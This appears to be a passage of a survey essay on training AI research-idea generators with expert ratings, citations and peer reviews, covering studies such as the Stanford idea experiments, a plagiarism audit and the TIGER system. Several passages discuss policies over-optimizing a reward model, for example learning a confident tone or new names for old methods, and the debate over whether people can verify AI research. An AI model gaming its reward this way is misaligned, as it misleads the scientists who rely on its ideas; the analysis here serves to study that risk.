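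Si and colleagues mainly attribute the difference in reviews to what reviewers could see. Those who read only the idea tended to assume that it would work. One wrote that it would be a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers of the finished projects saw that the improvements were small, comparisons with earlier methods were missing, and the methods needed a lot of computing.

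This explains why scores would fall, but it doesn't explain as well why the AI ideas' scores fell further, since the human ideas went through the same change. One possible reason, which the study didn't test, is how the AI ideas were selected. The system had chosen from thousands of ideas the ones that looked best on paper, whereas each person wrote one. Such heavy selection on appearance favors ideas that look better than they are. If this is the reason, a policy trained on the same kind of rating should have the same problem, because training also selects for what looks good.

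Even the novelty score of the AI ideas fell by a full point, although the methods hadn't changed. Either some of the original score reflected something other than novelty, or the second set of reviewers knew of more earlier work.

The ratings were also poor predictors of which ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. AI ideas rated more exciting tended to become less exciting projects (−0.32). With 24 ideas, though, chance could plausibly explain any correlation weaker than about ±0.4. A rough calculation puts the true overall correlation for AI ideas between −0.5 and 0.3, so there could be a weak positive link but not a strong one. Noise in both sets of scores would also make any real link look weaker.

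This result weakens the case for training on ratings that experts give before anyone has tested an idea. A reward model trained on the first set of scores would have learned to score the AI ideas about 0.8 points higher overall, a gap that the finished projects did not support. The evidence is narrow, however. All the ideas were about prompting, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. The scores given after execution were also still opinions, though better informed.

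In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used a more objective measure by asking which of two research ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and connected it to a paper search. In natural language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time and beat 25 human experts by a wide margin. Its training labels came from published results instead of opinions, as did the labels for the 11,488 pairs in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026).

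### Searching for the originals

An idea can also work without being new. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to presume plagiarism in 50 AI-written research documents and look for the sources. The documents were 36 new proposals generated with Si and colleagues' code, four of their published examples, and ten papers by AI Scientist.

Experts gave a 5 when a document's method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 when a large part of it came from two or three. For each 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score based on their reply. The authors confirmed the overlap in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The share rises to 36% if it includes six more documents for which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

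Two of the four examples from the blind study were among the confirmed cases. One proposed measuring a model's uncertainty by building a "resonance graph" from its answers. A 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun had already described the same method, with a "weighted adjacency matrix" in place of the resonance graph. The reviewers in the blind study missed this, although 80 of their 298 reviews linked to earlier papers to explain why an idea wasn't new.

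People also reinvent existing ideas, and the audit included no human proposals, so it can't show whether models do this more often. Experts told to expect copying may also overstate it. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the earlier paper lowered the score by two points or more. But an expert with limited time will miss some sources.

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether programs could do the experts' job. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then measured how many of these each method caught:

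| Method | Disguised papers caught |
|---|---|
| Language model given the source paper | 89% |
| Language model searching a database of papers | 51–69% |
| Language model relying on memory | 1–33% |
| OpenScholar, an academic search system | 0 of 36 |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker | 0 of 36 |

The ranges cover two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Once a model has the right paper in front of it, it usually recognizes the copy, so the difficulty is mostly in finding the paper. Real proposals should be harder still, because each of these had a single source. (The test contained no original proposals, so it doesn't show how often the programs would raise false alarms.)

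In the proposed loop, a rater who didn't know the 2023 paper would have trained the reward model to favor new terminology for an old method.

### Expert comparisons from 2026

Experts still disagree when they compare ideas from newer models. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer scientists make more than 6,000 blind comparisons of ideas from 14 models and five agent systems, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to draft and revise. Two raters who saw the same pair agreed 56.8% of the time about overall quality and 54.4% about novelty, with ties counting as half. Raters had to judge novelty without looking anything up. The study included no human ideas, so its results don't show whether AI's ideas are now better than people's.

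The ranking of the systems nevertheless hardly changed when Chen and colleagues recalculated it from random halves of the raters. The raters' preferences seem to have depended a lot on detail. Their ratings of overall quality followed specificity especially closely, and the top systems wrote formulas, algorithms and step-by-step experiments, while the bottom ones wrote something like an abstract. A snippet is too short to include such details, so its raters would have even less information to judge.

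Each request in the study contained the reference list of a published paper, and the systems had to propose a new idea from it. Systems whose ideas were closer to the paper's own idea ranked no higher (a correlation of −0.04). This is only weak evidence about whether highly ranked ideas hold up, because a good idea doesn't have to resemble the published one.

The best AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, matched the experts' votes 72.6% of the time on overall quality and 64.6% on feasibility. Most other judges scored in the low to mid 60s on overall quality. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI judges can't yet stand in for experts. That seems a little too strong for Gemini 3 Pro, which agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with each other, although the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Its result is some evidence that a model can predict expert judgment, but not that the judgment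 is right.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the kinds of ideas people and models have, without having them rated. For each of 11,683 published papers, they gave nine models the titles and abstracts of a few earlier works behind it and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the ideas, including its own, by motivation. About 12% of the human ideas were meant to connect separate literatures, methods or lines of evidence, compared with 47–64% of the models' ideas, depending on the model.

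Under the proposal, experts would reward useful connections. Models already suggest connections about half the time, so the training depends on experts recognizing which ones are useful, which is hard to do before the ideas are tested. Part of the gap between human and model ideas may come from the comparison itself, because the human ideas had survived experiments and peer review while the models' ideas were first attempts. People may also start with many connections and drop the ones that fail.

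### How many approved ideas would be real

Even very good experts would approve mostly bad ideas if real insights are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 snippet in 1,000 is a real insight, and that experts approve 90% of the real ones and wrongly approve 5% of the rest. Starting from 100,000 snippets, and repeating the check with other experts who are equally good and make their mistakes independently, the numbers are:

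| | Real insights | Other snippets | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Approved once | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Approved twice | 81 | about 250 | 24% |
| Approved three times | about 73 | about 12 | 85% |

Each check multiplies the odds that a snippet is real by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The second check helps this much only because its errors are independent of the first check's. If the second expert has the same training and repeats half of the first expert's mistakes, about 2,500 bad snippets survive alongside the 81 real ones, so only 3% of the survivors are real. A second reviewer who hadn't read the 2023 paper would probably have approved the resonance graph too. A literature search or an experiment is wrong in different cases from a reader, so it adds much more than a second reader does.

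These error rates are also optimistic, given how often experts disagreed in the studies above. If an expert approves 60% of real insights and 40% of everything else, approval multiplies the odds that an idea is a real insight by only 1.5. Real insights would then make up 0.15% of approved ideas, compared with 0.1% of all ideas.

If training made the policy write snippets in the same mix as the approved pile, the share of real insights would rise from 0.1% to 1.8%. That would still be a big improvement, and useful to a laboratory with a cheap test. But 98% of the approvals that the reward model learns from would be mistakes. The model will learn whatever the wrongly approved snippets have in common, such as a confident tone or an unfamiliar term, much more easily than whatever the 90 real insights share.

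### Recognizing a good idea versus having one

The proposal relies on experts recognizing good ideas that they wouldn't have had themselves. For some problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. People who work on AI safety have long argued about how far this extends to research, because they want to know whether humans could rely on research done by AI.

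In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) wrote that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". In the discussion that followed, he argued that even a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognize an important new concept without being able to come up with one, and that checking a theory in physics is far easier than inventing it. He also thought that someone who tries as hard as possible to produce a theory that looks great even after careful evaluation has a good chance of producing a great one. Training on expert ratings relies on nearly the same assumption. But he added that judging work in machine learning takes more data than a paper usually contains, such as a replication or a look at the code.

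The title refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky thinks people couldn't verify the most important contributions an AI might make, including research on how to keep AI safe. Yudkowsky has also asked how people who can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones could end up with an AI that reports the good ones, since training on bad labels should produce bad results.

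In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth objects to the general rule. He points out that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it stops. Christiano replied that you can send back a program that is hard to judge and ask for a clearer one, and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. Wentworth countered that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. Christiano thinks a decent chance of catching each problem is enough.

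Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, adds that people miss flaws because they don't know what to pay attention to. Wentworth argues that most things in an ordinary house are worse than they need to be in ways their owner has never noticed. Another example is a paper on inflammation during skull surgery, whose text alone doesn't contain enough information for a reader to tell reliably whether the result is correct.

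In the Stanford studies, writing an idea took a person about 5.5 hours, rating it took 32 minutes, and carrying it out took 103 hours. Rating was ten times quicker than writing, as Christiano would expect, but the ratings barely predicted how the projects would turn out. Carrying out the ideas did change reviewers' minds, but it took almost 19 times as long as writing them. Once the results were in, reviewers needed less than an hour to find weaknesses that earlier readers had missed. These findings suggest that Christiano's rule works well for finished research, and that the qualification about needing more data applies to bare ideas, including snippets, which come with no data.

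The plagiarism audit supports both sides. A language model usually recognized the copying when it was given the right paper, which fits Christiano's argument about flaws that somebody has pointed out. The original reviewers had missed the source of the resonance graph, which fits Wentworth's argument about not knowing what to look for. But this problem was fairly simple to fix, since experts found many sources when told to look for them.

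None of these studies tests the full form of Yudkowsky's objection, which concerns AI systems far more capable than the people judging them. A weaker form applies even to less capable systems whenever ratings carry almost no information about results, and this may have been nearly true of the ratings in the execution study.

Experts in the loop could easily follow Christiano's advice to send back whatever is hard to judge by refusing to rate any snippet that doesn't name an affordable test. For the aftershock idea, a trial on patients with known diagnoses would be enough. But the policy would then learn to avoid ideas that nobody yet knows how to test, and some of those may be among the best.

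## Training an idea generator on individual researchers' ratings

The Stanford researchers collected hundreds of expert ratings but never trained a model on them. In November 2026 another team did so with *TIGER*, a system that uses one researcher's ratings to train a small language model to write ideas that the same researcher will like. This comes close to carrying out the proposal, but the ratings record what researchers like, which may not be what is original.

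### From ratings to a reward

The team started with 400 real requests for research ideas that people had submitted to a service called Hypogenic AI. The requests covered fields from machine learning to medicine and the humanities. Five language models each wrote one idea per request, 2,000 in total. Two PhD researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2 by how much they liked it, without knowing which model had written it. Three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) gave each idea seven scores from 0 to 100 for qualities such as novelty and feasibility, and the team added these up.

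Next, the team trained a separate reward model for each of the five raters, using all five ideas for a request at once rather than splitting the ratings into preference pairs. Each idea gets a target share proportional to e^(rating/0.5), and the reward model learns to reproduce these shares. If a researcher rates the five ideas 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1, the shares are about 85%, 12%, 1.6%, 1.6% and 0.2%. Training therefore focuses mostly on identifying the favorite and much less on ordering the rest. A second, weaker loss term keeps the predicted scores close to the actual ratings, so that a score of 1 means roughly the same as a rating of 1.

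The policy was Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), small enough to run on a single high-end chip. It wrote eight ideas for each request, and each idea earned this reward:

R = s_taste − p_faith − p_nov − p_feas − p_sig − p_coh − p_fmt − p_len

| Term | Source | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| s_taste | Reward model, reading a neutral rewrite of the idea | Reward what the researcher likes without rewarding persuasive wording |
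| p_faith | Quality judge | Prevent invented gaps in the literature, and hoped-for results presented as findings |
| p_nov | Quality judge | Prevent old work under a new name |
| p_feas | Quality judge | Prevent studies that nobody could run or that couldn't test the claim |
| p_sig | Quality judge | Prevent ideas that would matter little even if they worked |
| p_coh | Quality judge | Prevent a mismatch between question, method and evaluation |
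| p_fmt | Automatic check | Prevent output that breaks the required structure |
| p_len | Automatic check | Prevent the policy from earning more by writing more |

The quality judge is another language model, which scores each of five qualities from 0 to 4. The penalty is (4 − score)/4, so it ranges from 0 for a perfect score to 1 point for a zero. Broken formatting adds a 2-point penalty. The length penalty starts at 2,000 characters and reaches its maximum of 2 points at 4,000.

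Suppose the reward model gives the aftershock idea 1.0 for taste, and the quality judge gives it 3 for novelty, 3 for feasibility and 4 for everything else. The penalties add up to 0.5, so the reward is 0.5. A slicker idea scores 1.4 for taste, but it is a known method under a new name (novelty 0) and its description exaggerates a gap in the literature (faithfulness 2). Its penalties add up to 1.5, so its reward is −0.1. GRPO would then raise the probability of the aftershock idea relative to the slicker one.

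Together, the five quality penalties can subtract 5 points, while a person's ratings span only 4. For the novelty penalty, the quality judge compares the idea only with the literature review supplied with the request, so an old idea that the review leaves out can pass as new.

The team set the KL penalty to zero, so the penalties above and a limit on the size of each update had to constrain the policy. Each update used 48 requests and 384 new ideas, which the reward model scored without further help from the researchers. The researchers did not rate the trained policy's ideas for another round of training, so the team went through the loop only once.

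### How well the reward models predicted the researchers

The team tested the reward models on 80 requests that they hadn't trained on. The table gives the share of pairs that each model put in the same order as the researcher, leaving out pairs that the researcher had rated equally:

| Whose ratings trained the reward model | Predicting PhD 1 | Predicting PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 76.6% | 80.0% |
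| The other researcher | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

The top row is good evidence that a model can learn a researcher's judgment, but its results are slightly inflated because the team used the same 80 requests to choose which version of each model to keep. The pairs may also have been easy, because the five models that wrote the ideas ranged from Qwen3-8B to the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. A reward model could get many pairs right by recognizing the stronger model's work. That would help less during policy training, when all eight ideas come from the same model.

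The AI judges were poor substitutes for the two researchers. The reward model trained on Haiku's scores predicted the second researcher's judgments slightly less accurately than chance. The comparison is not quite even because the models trained on AI scores were also given the literature review, but that should have helped them.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found a similar weakness when models judged proposals for AI safety research. It tested 19 models on 92 pairs of proposals for which an experienced researcher had a confident preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Terra and Haiku, two of TIGER's AI judges, agreed 48% and 56% of the time, both close to chance. This matters for TIGER because AI judges made most of its final comparisons.

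The two researchers' reward models were nearly interchangeable. The other person's model did 1.9 percentage points worse for the first researcher and 5.3 points worse for the second. Similar comparisons among the AI judges had a margin of error of about three points, so the first gap could easily be due to chance. Most of what the models learned seems to apply to both researchers.

### What the researchers preferred

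For the final test, each researcher compared 30 pairs of ideas without knowing their sources. One idea in each pair came from the policy trained for that researcher, and the other came from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The first researcher preferred the TIGER idea in 19 of the 30 pairs, and the second in 17.

Neither result differs from chance at the usual 5% threshold. If a researcher had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 11 would still occur about 20% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 17 to 13 about 58% of the time. Passing the threshold would have taken 21 wins out of 30. The two results combined give 36 wins out of 60, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 16% of the time. The test was too small to reliably detect a preference of this size. If the true win rate were 60%, a researcher would need about 200 comparisons to have an 80%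 chance of detecting it.

The question was "which idea do you prefer?", so even a clear win would not have shown that the ideas were more original. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and the researchers never compared the trained policy with the untrained Qwen3-8B. Matching GPT-4.1 is respectable for a model this small, but we can't tell from these comparisons how much of that came from the training.

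Terra preferred ideas from the policy trained on its own scores to ideas from the untrained model in 60 of 76 pairs. The trained policy also won 60 of 76 pairs when the untrained model wrote eight ideas and Terra's reward model picked the best. In a separate test, each AI judge chose between ideas from its own policy and ideas from a policy trained for another AI judge. The judges chose their own policy's ideas in 128 of 180 comparisons, or 71%. The method can therefore produce ideas that a particular AI judge prefers, but the human test leaves open whether it does the same for people.

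In one published example, the policy was asked for ways to build practice environments in which language models learn to use software tools. Before training, it proposed "dynamic" environments with several agents, but gave little more detail. After training on Haiku's scores, it proposed comparing environments that follow explicit programmed rules with ones that track events loosely in text, then measuring which kind trains agents that cope better with disturbances. The predicted score rose from 3.27 to 4.64 out of 7. The second idea is much easier to test, though not obviously more original.

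### How much of the gain came from taste

The team also trained three versions of the Terra policy, each with one part of the system missing. Terra then compared them with the full version:

| Missing part | Wins for full TIGER, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 |
| Taste reward | 51 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 |

The taste reward clearly helped, while the result for neutral rewriting could be due to chance. But removing the quality judge hurt the results far more than removing the taste reward did. The quality judge applies the same checklist for every researcher and doesn't use their ratings.

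Training on taste without the quality judge may have made the policy worse than no training at all. Against full TIGER, the untrained model won 16 of 76 comparisons and the version trained without the quality judge won 7. Nobody compared those two directly, but if Terra's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the untrained model would win about 72% of the time. By the same calculation, a policy trained on the quality judge without the taste reward would beat the untrained model about 65% of the time. These estimates are rough because the samples are small, but the 72% figure is what one would expect from over-optimization.

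All of these results depend on Terra's judgments. Terra and the quality judge are both language models and may favor the same things, so the quality judge might have seemed less important if people had made the comparisons. People could make all 76 comparisons in a few hours.

### The cost of expert labels

Rating the original ideas takes much more expert time. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists took 15 minutes on average to rate five hypotheses, or three minutes each. At that speed, one expert would need 100 hours to provide 2,000 ratings for a system like TIGER, about as long as participants in the Stanford study needed to test a single idea by carrying it out.

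More careful ratings take longer. In the study by Baig and colleagues, researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. At that rate, 2,000 proposals would take 200 hours. The researchers then spent an hour discussing each batch in pairs, which would bring the total to about 333 hours.

Discussion seems to have brought researchers' preferences closer to those of others. When researchers rated alone, others agreed with their preferences 53% of the time. For strong preferences, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the gain came from more than having a second opinion. These comparisons used only 44 to 70 pairs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

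Even so, having experts spend three minutes rating each idea is only practical with a reward model. Without one, an expert would have to score all 384 ideas in each TIGER update, which would take 19 hours.

### Learning one researcher's taste from 15 choices

Developers could take up less of each researcher's time by starting with a general model of scientific taste and adjusting it for each person. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang et al., 2026) did this with 15 choices per person. At three minutes per proposal, judging the 30 proposals would take an hour and a half.

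Their method has a language model score every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria, which are generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. A formula then predicts which of two proposals a researcher will prefer:

preference for A over B = sum of weight × (A's score − B's score) + adjustments from rules

Suppose idea A scores two levels higher than idea B on novelty, B scores two levels higher on generality, and they are otherwise equal. A researcher who gives novelty a weight of 0.5 and generality a weight of 0.3 prefers A by 0.4. A researcher with those two weights swapped prefers B by 0.4.

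The general weights come from three AI judges that could see how each piece of research later turned out and how other scientists received it, which is the "hindsight" in the title. During training, a language model with access to the same kind of evidence also improves the scoring instructions. Fan and colleagues check that these instructions contain no later results, because the finished system has to judge proposals before anyone knows the outcome. Each researcher's 15 choices then shift the weights and can add if-then rules. The system keeps a rule only if, when tested on choices left out of the fitting, it corrects at least one prediction and doesn't make any correct prediction wrong.

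Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made ten more choices to test the method. It scored 0.693, where 1 would mean predicting every choice correctly and confident choices count more. The best rival method scored 0.642, but the general weights alone scored 0.680. Adding the personal part therefore raised the score by about as much as predicting one more of the 70 choices correctly. With a smaller language model, it raised the score more, from 0.538 to 0.613, or about five choices.

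Two of the researchers judged the same ten pairs and disagreed on five of them. A general model makes the same prediction for both people, so on those five pairs it must get five of their ten combined choices right. The personal models got eight right. On the five pairs where the researchers agreed, personalization made no difference overall. Across all ten pairs, the number of correct predictions rose from 4 to 8 for one researcher and fell from 7 to 6 for the other. Fan and colleagues chose this case to illustrate what personal models can do, so it is less informative about how often they do it.

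A trial with 20 researchers from several fields compared the personal system with a language model that was given the same researcher's earlier choices. When the two ranked proposals differently and one proposal got more attention, it was the personal system's proposal 68% of the time. Attention meant opening, editing or adopting a proposal, so the trial didn't measure whether the research would succeed.

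The method ranks proposals but doesn't train a model to write them. Its predictions could replace TIGER's reward model, saving each researcher almost all of the 100 hours. The policy would then mostly follow the general weights.

### Whose taste to learn

TIGER's designers wanted to serve one researcher at a time, but the proposal could also combine everyone's ratings. The argument for keeping ratings separate is that an average may not represent anyone's preferences. Gârbacea (2026) makes this argument about chatbots in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a model trained on the average gives everyone direct answers. *PEBS* (2026) makes a similar point about reward models, which can be accurate on average but inaccurate for individual raters.

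Averaging ratings has another drawback for scientific ideas. Suppose four of ten experts rate the aftershock idea 2 and the other six rate it −1, while all ten rate the DNA idea 1. The averages are 0.2 and 1, so a pooled reward favors the DNA idea, but personal models for the four enthusiasts would favor the aftershock idea. Their preference matters because one enthusiast is often enough to get an idea tested, and an unusual idea may never have more than a few.

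The argument for pooling is that a person's ratings contain mistakes as well as taste. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions between their researchers and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by cause:

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalize | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
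| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% |
| The text was confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer the request | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Only the difference in the second row is clearly a matter of taste. Misreadings are mostly random, so a reward model has little to learn from them. But a researcher who doesn't know some earlier work will keep rating its ideas as new, and a personal model can learn that pattern just as easily as a real preference. The model can also learn differences about facts, where at least one of the two researchers is wrong.

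A policy trained on one scientist's ratings can reinforce that scientist's blind spots. Scientists surveyed by Bao and colleagues were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own, even though they found them less novel. A policy trained on one scientist's overall preferences would therefore probably drift towards that scientist's existing work. Pooling many scientists' ratings partly cancels out these preferences because they differ, but a dislike shared by the whole field would remain. Bao and colleagues also warn that a model of today's taste will need updating as the field's standards change.

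Pooling also makes the labels easier to collect, since 20 researchers could each spend five hours instead of one spending 100. The results can be stable even when individuals disagree. Experts disagreed in Chen and colleagues' comparison of idea generators, but rankings from random halves of the group had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking. However, ranking a few systems with thousands of votes is much easier than scoring single ideas with one or two votes each.

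Developers can also combine the two approaches. *PEBS* uses partial pooling, which moves each rater's estimate towards the group's, especially for raters with little data. In a simple version, a rater's own data gets a weight of n/(n + k), where n is the number of ratings and a larger k gives the group more weight. If k is 50, the weight is 23% for someone with 15 ratings and 98% for someone with 2,000. Fan and colleagues' method is similar in that it starts from general weights and adjusts them using a few choices.

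Gârbacea accepts that personal models can trap people in their existing views, and proposes to personalize within limits that apply to everyone. TIGER already has roughly this structure, with a personal taste score and shared quality penalties. For scientific ideas, the table of disagreements suggests which judgments to share and which to personalize. It makes sense to pool experts' knowledge about whether an idea is new or feasible, and let them correct each other, because the answer is the same for everyone. Researchers can reasonably differ on how much risk to take or which problem to spend the next two years on.

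The researcher whose ratings trained the policy shouldn't be the only one to review its ideas. The policy has learned to produce ideas that person approves of, including ones they approve of by mistake, so their approval adds little new evidence. A colleague from another field is more likely to notice that a seemingly new method has been used there for years.

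## Using citations, peer reviews and published papers in place of new ratings

One expert needs about 100 hours to rate 2,000 ideas, and a reward model can learn from far more data than that. Scientists have already recorded many more judgments in the papers they cite, the scores they give as reviewers, and the work their journals publish. Turning these into training labels costs very little. Reviewers and citing authors have also usually seen some results, which gives their judgments an advantage over ratings of untested ideas. In the Stanford studies, experts' ratings of untested ideas barely predicted how the projects turned out.

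### Citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds 720,341 preference pairs from citation counts. An expert who spent three minutes on each paper in those pairs would need about 72,000 hours, or 36 years of full-time work.

The pairs came from 2.1 million arXiv papers published through 2024. Each pair had two papers from the same subfield and about the same time, and the one with more citations counted as preferred. The gap had to be at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count, so 20 citations against 12 qualified but 100 against 80 didn't. Physics papers made up 83% of the pairs.

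The reward model, which I'll call the citation judge, is a language model that compares papers in pairs instead of scoring each one. It reads two titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. GRPO training gives it a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one example it correctly picked a paper on a general training algorithm over one on producing training data, reasoning that optimization methods stay useful for longer. This reasoning is sensible, but it also shows a limit of using citations as a label. Citations depend heavily on how many other researchers can use a paper, so a brilliant answer to a narrow question may get few.

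These are the results for the 30-billion-parameter version:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

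The scoring was strict, because an answer counted only if the judge picked the right paper in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%. But the pairs were easy. In the main test, the two papers' citation counts differed by at least 32 and by at least half the higher count. Each ICLR pair matched a paper from the top tenth of review scores with one from the bottom tenth, after the researchers had removed the papers that reviewers disagreed about most. As with TIGER's reward models, the judge would probably do worse on ideas that all come from one policy.

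GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test without this training, and chance could explain the difference of about one point between it and the trained model. So a strong general model can already predict citations about as well as the trained one. The training mainly gives developers a smaller model with similar accuracy, which matters when they need millions of comparisons.

Tong and colleagues also checked whether the judge relied on clues about the authors. They built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and appeared in the same quarter, and another 245 pairs on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so it is unlikely that the judge had only learned to recognize famous laboratories or popular subjects.

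A more serious problem is that abstracts usually report results, while snippets have none. *TastyBench*, a small test from December 2025, removed the results from 38 papers on one narrow topic and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 which ideas would gather citations fastest. All three did badly. Gemini improved to a correlation of 0.525 with the true ranking when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results. The models hadn't been trained for the task, and no humans tried it for comparison. Still, the citation judge could be much less accurate on snippets than on abstracts.

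### A generator trained on the citation judge

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge to train a policy. In each request, they gave the policy the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and asked for a follow-up idea with high potential impact. The policy wrote a group of ideas for each request, the judge compared every idea in the group with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won.

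With the four malaria ideas, this round robin would take six comparisons. If the aftershock idea beat two of its three rivals, its reward would be 0.67. The average reward in a group is always 0.5, however good the ideas are, so developers need a separate test to tell whether the policy is improving.

In that test, the trained 30-billion-parameter policy and its untrained version both proposed a follow-up to each of 200 papers. Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) chose the winners by majority vote, and the trained policy won 81.5% of the comparisons. No scientist rated the ideas and nobody carried them out. Since AI judges were often close to chance at predicting scientists' novelty ratings, these wins are weak evidence that scientists would find the trained policy's ideas more original.

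The researchers also trained the same policy with a reward model that had never seen the citation data. This version won 73.0%, so 23 of the main policy's 31.5 points above an even split didn't depend on citations. On requests built from papers published later in the year, the main policy won 83.0% and the other won 70.5%. As a rough estimate, learning from citations accounts for between a quarter and two fifths of the gain, and the rest comes from training on the preferences of an ordinary language model.

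The trained policy also won 54.2% of comparisons against GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, up from 30.3% before training. Those three models were again the judges, so each voted on its own ideas in a third of the comparisons.

### Novel papers are often recognized late

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as all its expected future citations, but they could train only on the citations it had received so far. The two can differ a lot for unusual work.

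Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, studied 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001 across all scientific fields. They counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had combined, and gave it a higher novelty score if those combinations were harder to make.

Wang and colleagues found that novel papers took longer to gain recognition and were less likely to be among the most cited over a short period. Over a longer period, highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited. Early citation counts are therefore most likely to mislabel the most novel work.

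Suppose that after a year and a half, a paper on the aftershock idea has 5 citations and a paper on the DNA idea has 40. The pair easily passes the thresholds, and the DNA paper is labeled as preferred. If the aftershock paper has 400 citations after fifteen years and the DNA paper has 120, the label should be reversed, but a reward model trained on the early counts has already learned to give lower scores to ideas like the aftershock one.

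Older papers in the training data have had time to collect citations, so the problem is worst for recent ones. The test on 2025 papers used citation counts from July 2026, when the papers were at most about a year and a half old. High accuracy on this test may partly mean that the judge predicts quick popularity well. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential late and suggest modeling how citations build up over time. A simpler fix would be to train only on papers at least ten years old, although the judge would then learn what researchers valued a decade ago.

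### Peer reviews and journal decisions

Reviews are available within months, and some conferences publish them for rejected papers too. A reward model can therefore be trained on examples of ideas that reviewers turned down, which are mostly missing from citation data.

Li, Jing and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to use peer reviews in *LDC*. They trained separate reward models for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness on 3,271 machine-learning papers with reviews, then used all three to train policies that wrote research ideas. Only the 2023 novelty scores came directly from reviewers. Llama 3 inferred the 2024 novelty scores and all the feasibility and effectiveness scores. It based the effectiveness scores mainly on the papers' experimental results, so the effectiveness reward model learned to predict from an idea how well it had worked.

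Li and colleagues also gave users an adjustable control for each quality. Raising the novelty control from 1 to 4 increased the average novelty score from 6.4 to 7.3 but lowered feasibility from 6.1 to 4.9. A second small network could adjust the controls sentence by sentence, for example to emphasize novelty in the method and feasibility in the experimental plan.

Fifteen experts rated ideas based on 30 papers. The average overall score for a policy built on Llama 2 was 4.4 after it had only imitated published ideas, 5.3 after training on the three rewards, and 5.6 with the adjustable controls. These scores somewhat support the claim that training on learned judgment yields ideas experts prefer. But the experts spent only about three minutes on each evaluation, and nobody tested the ideas.

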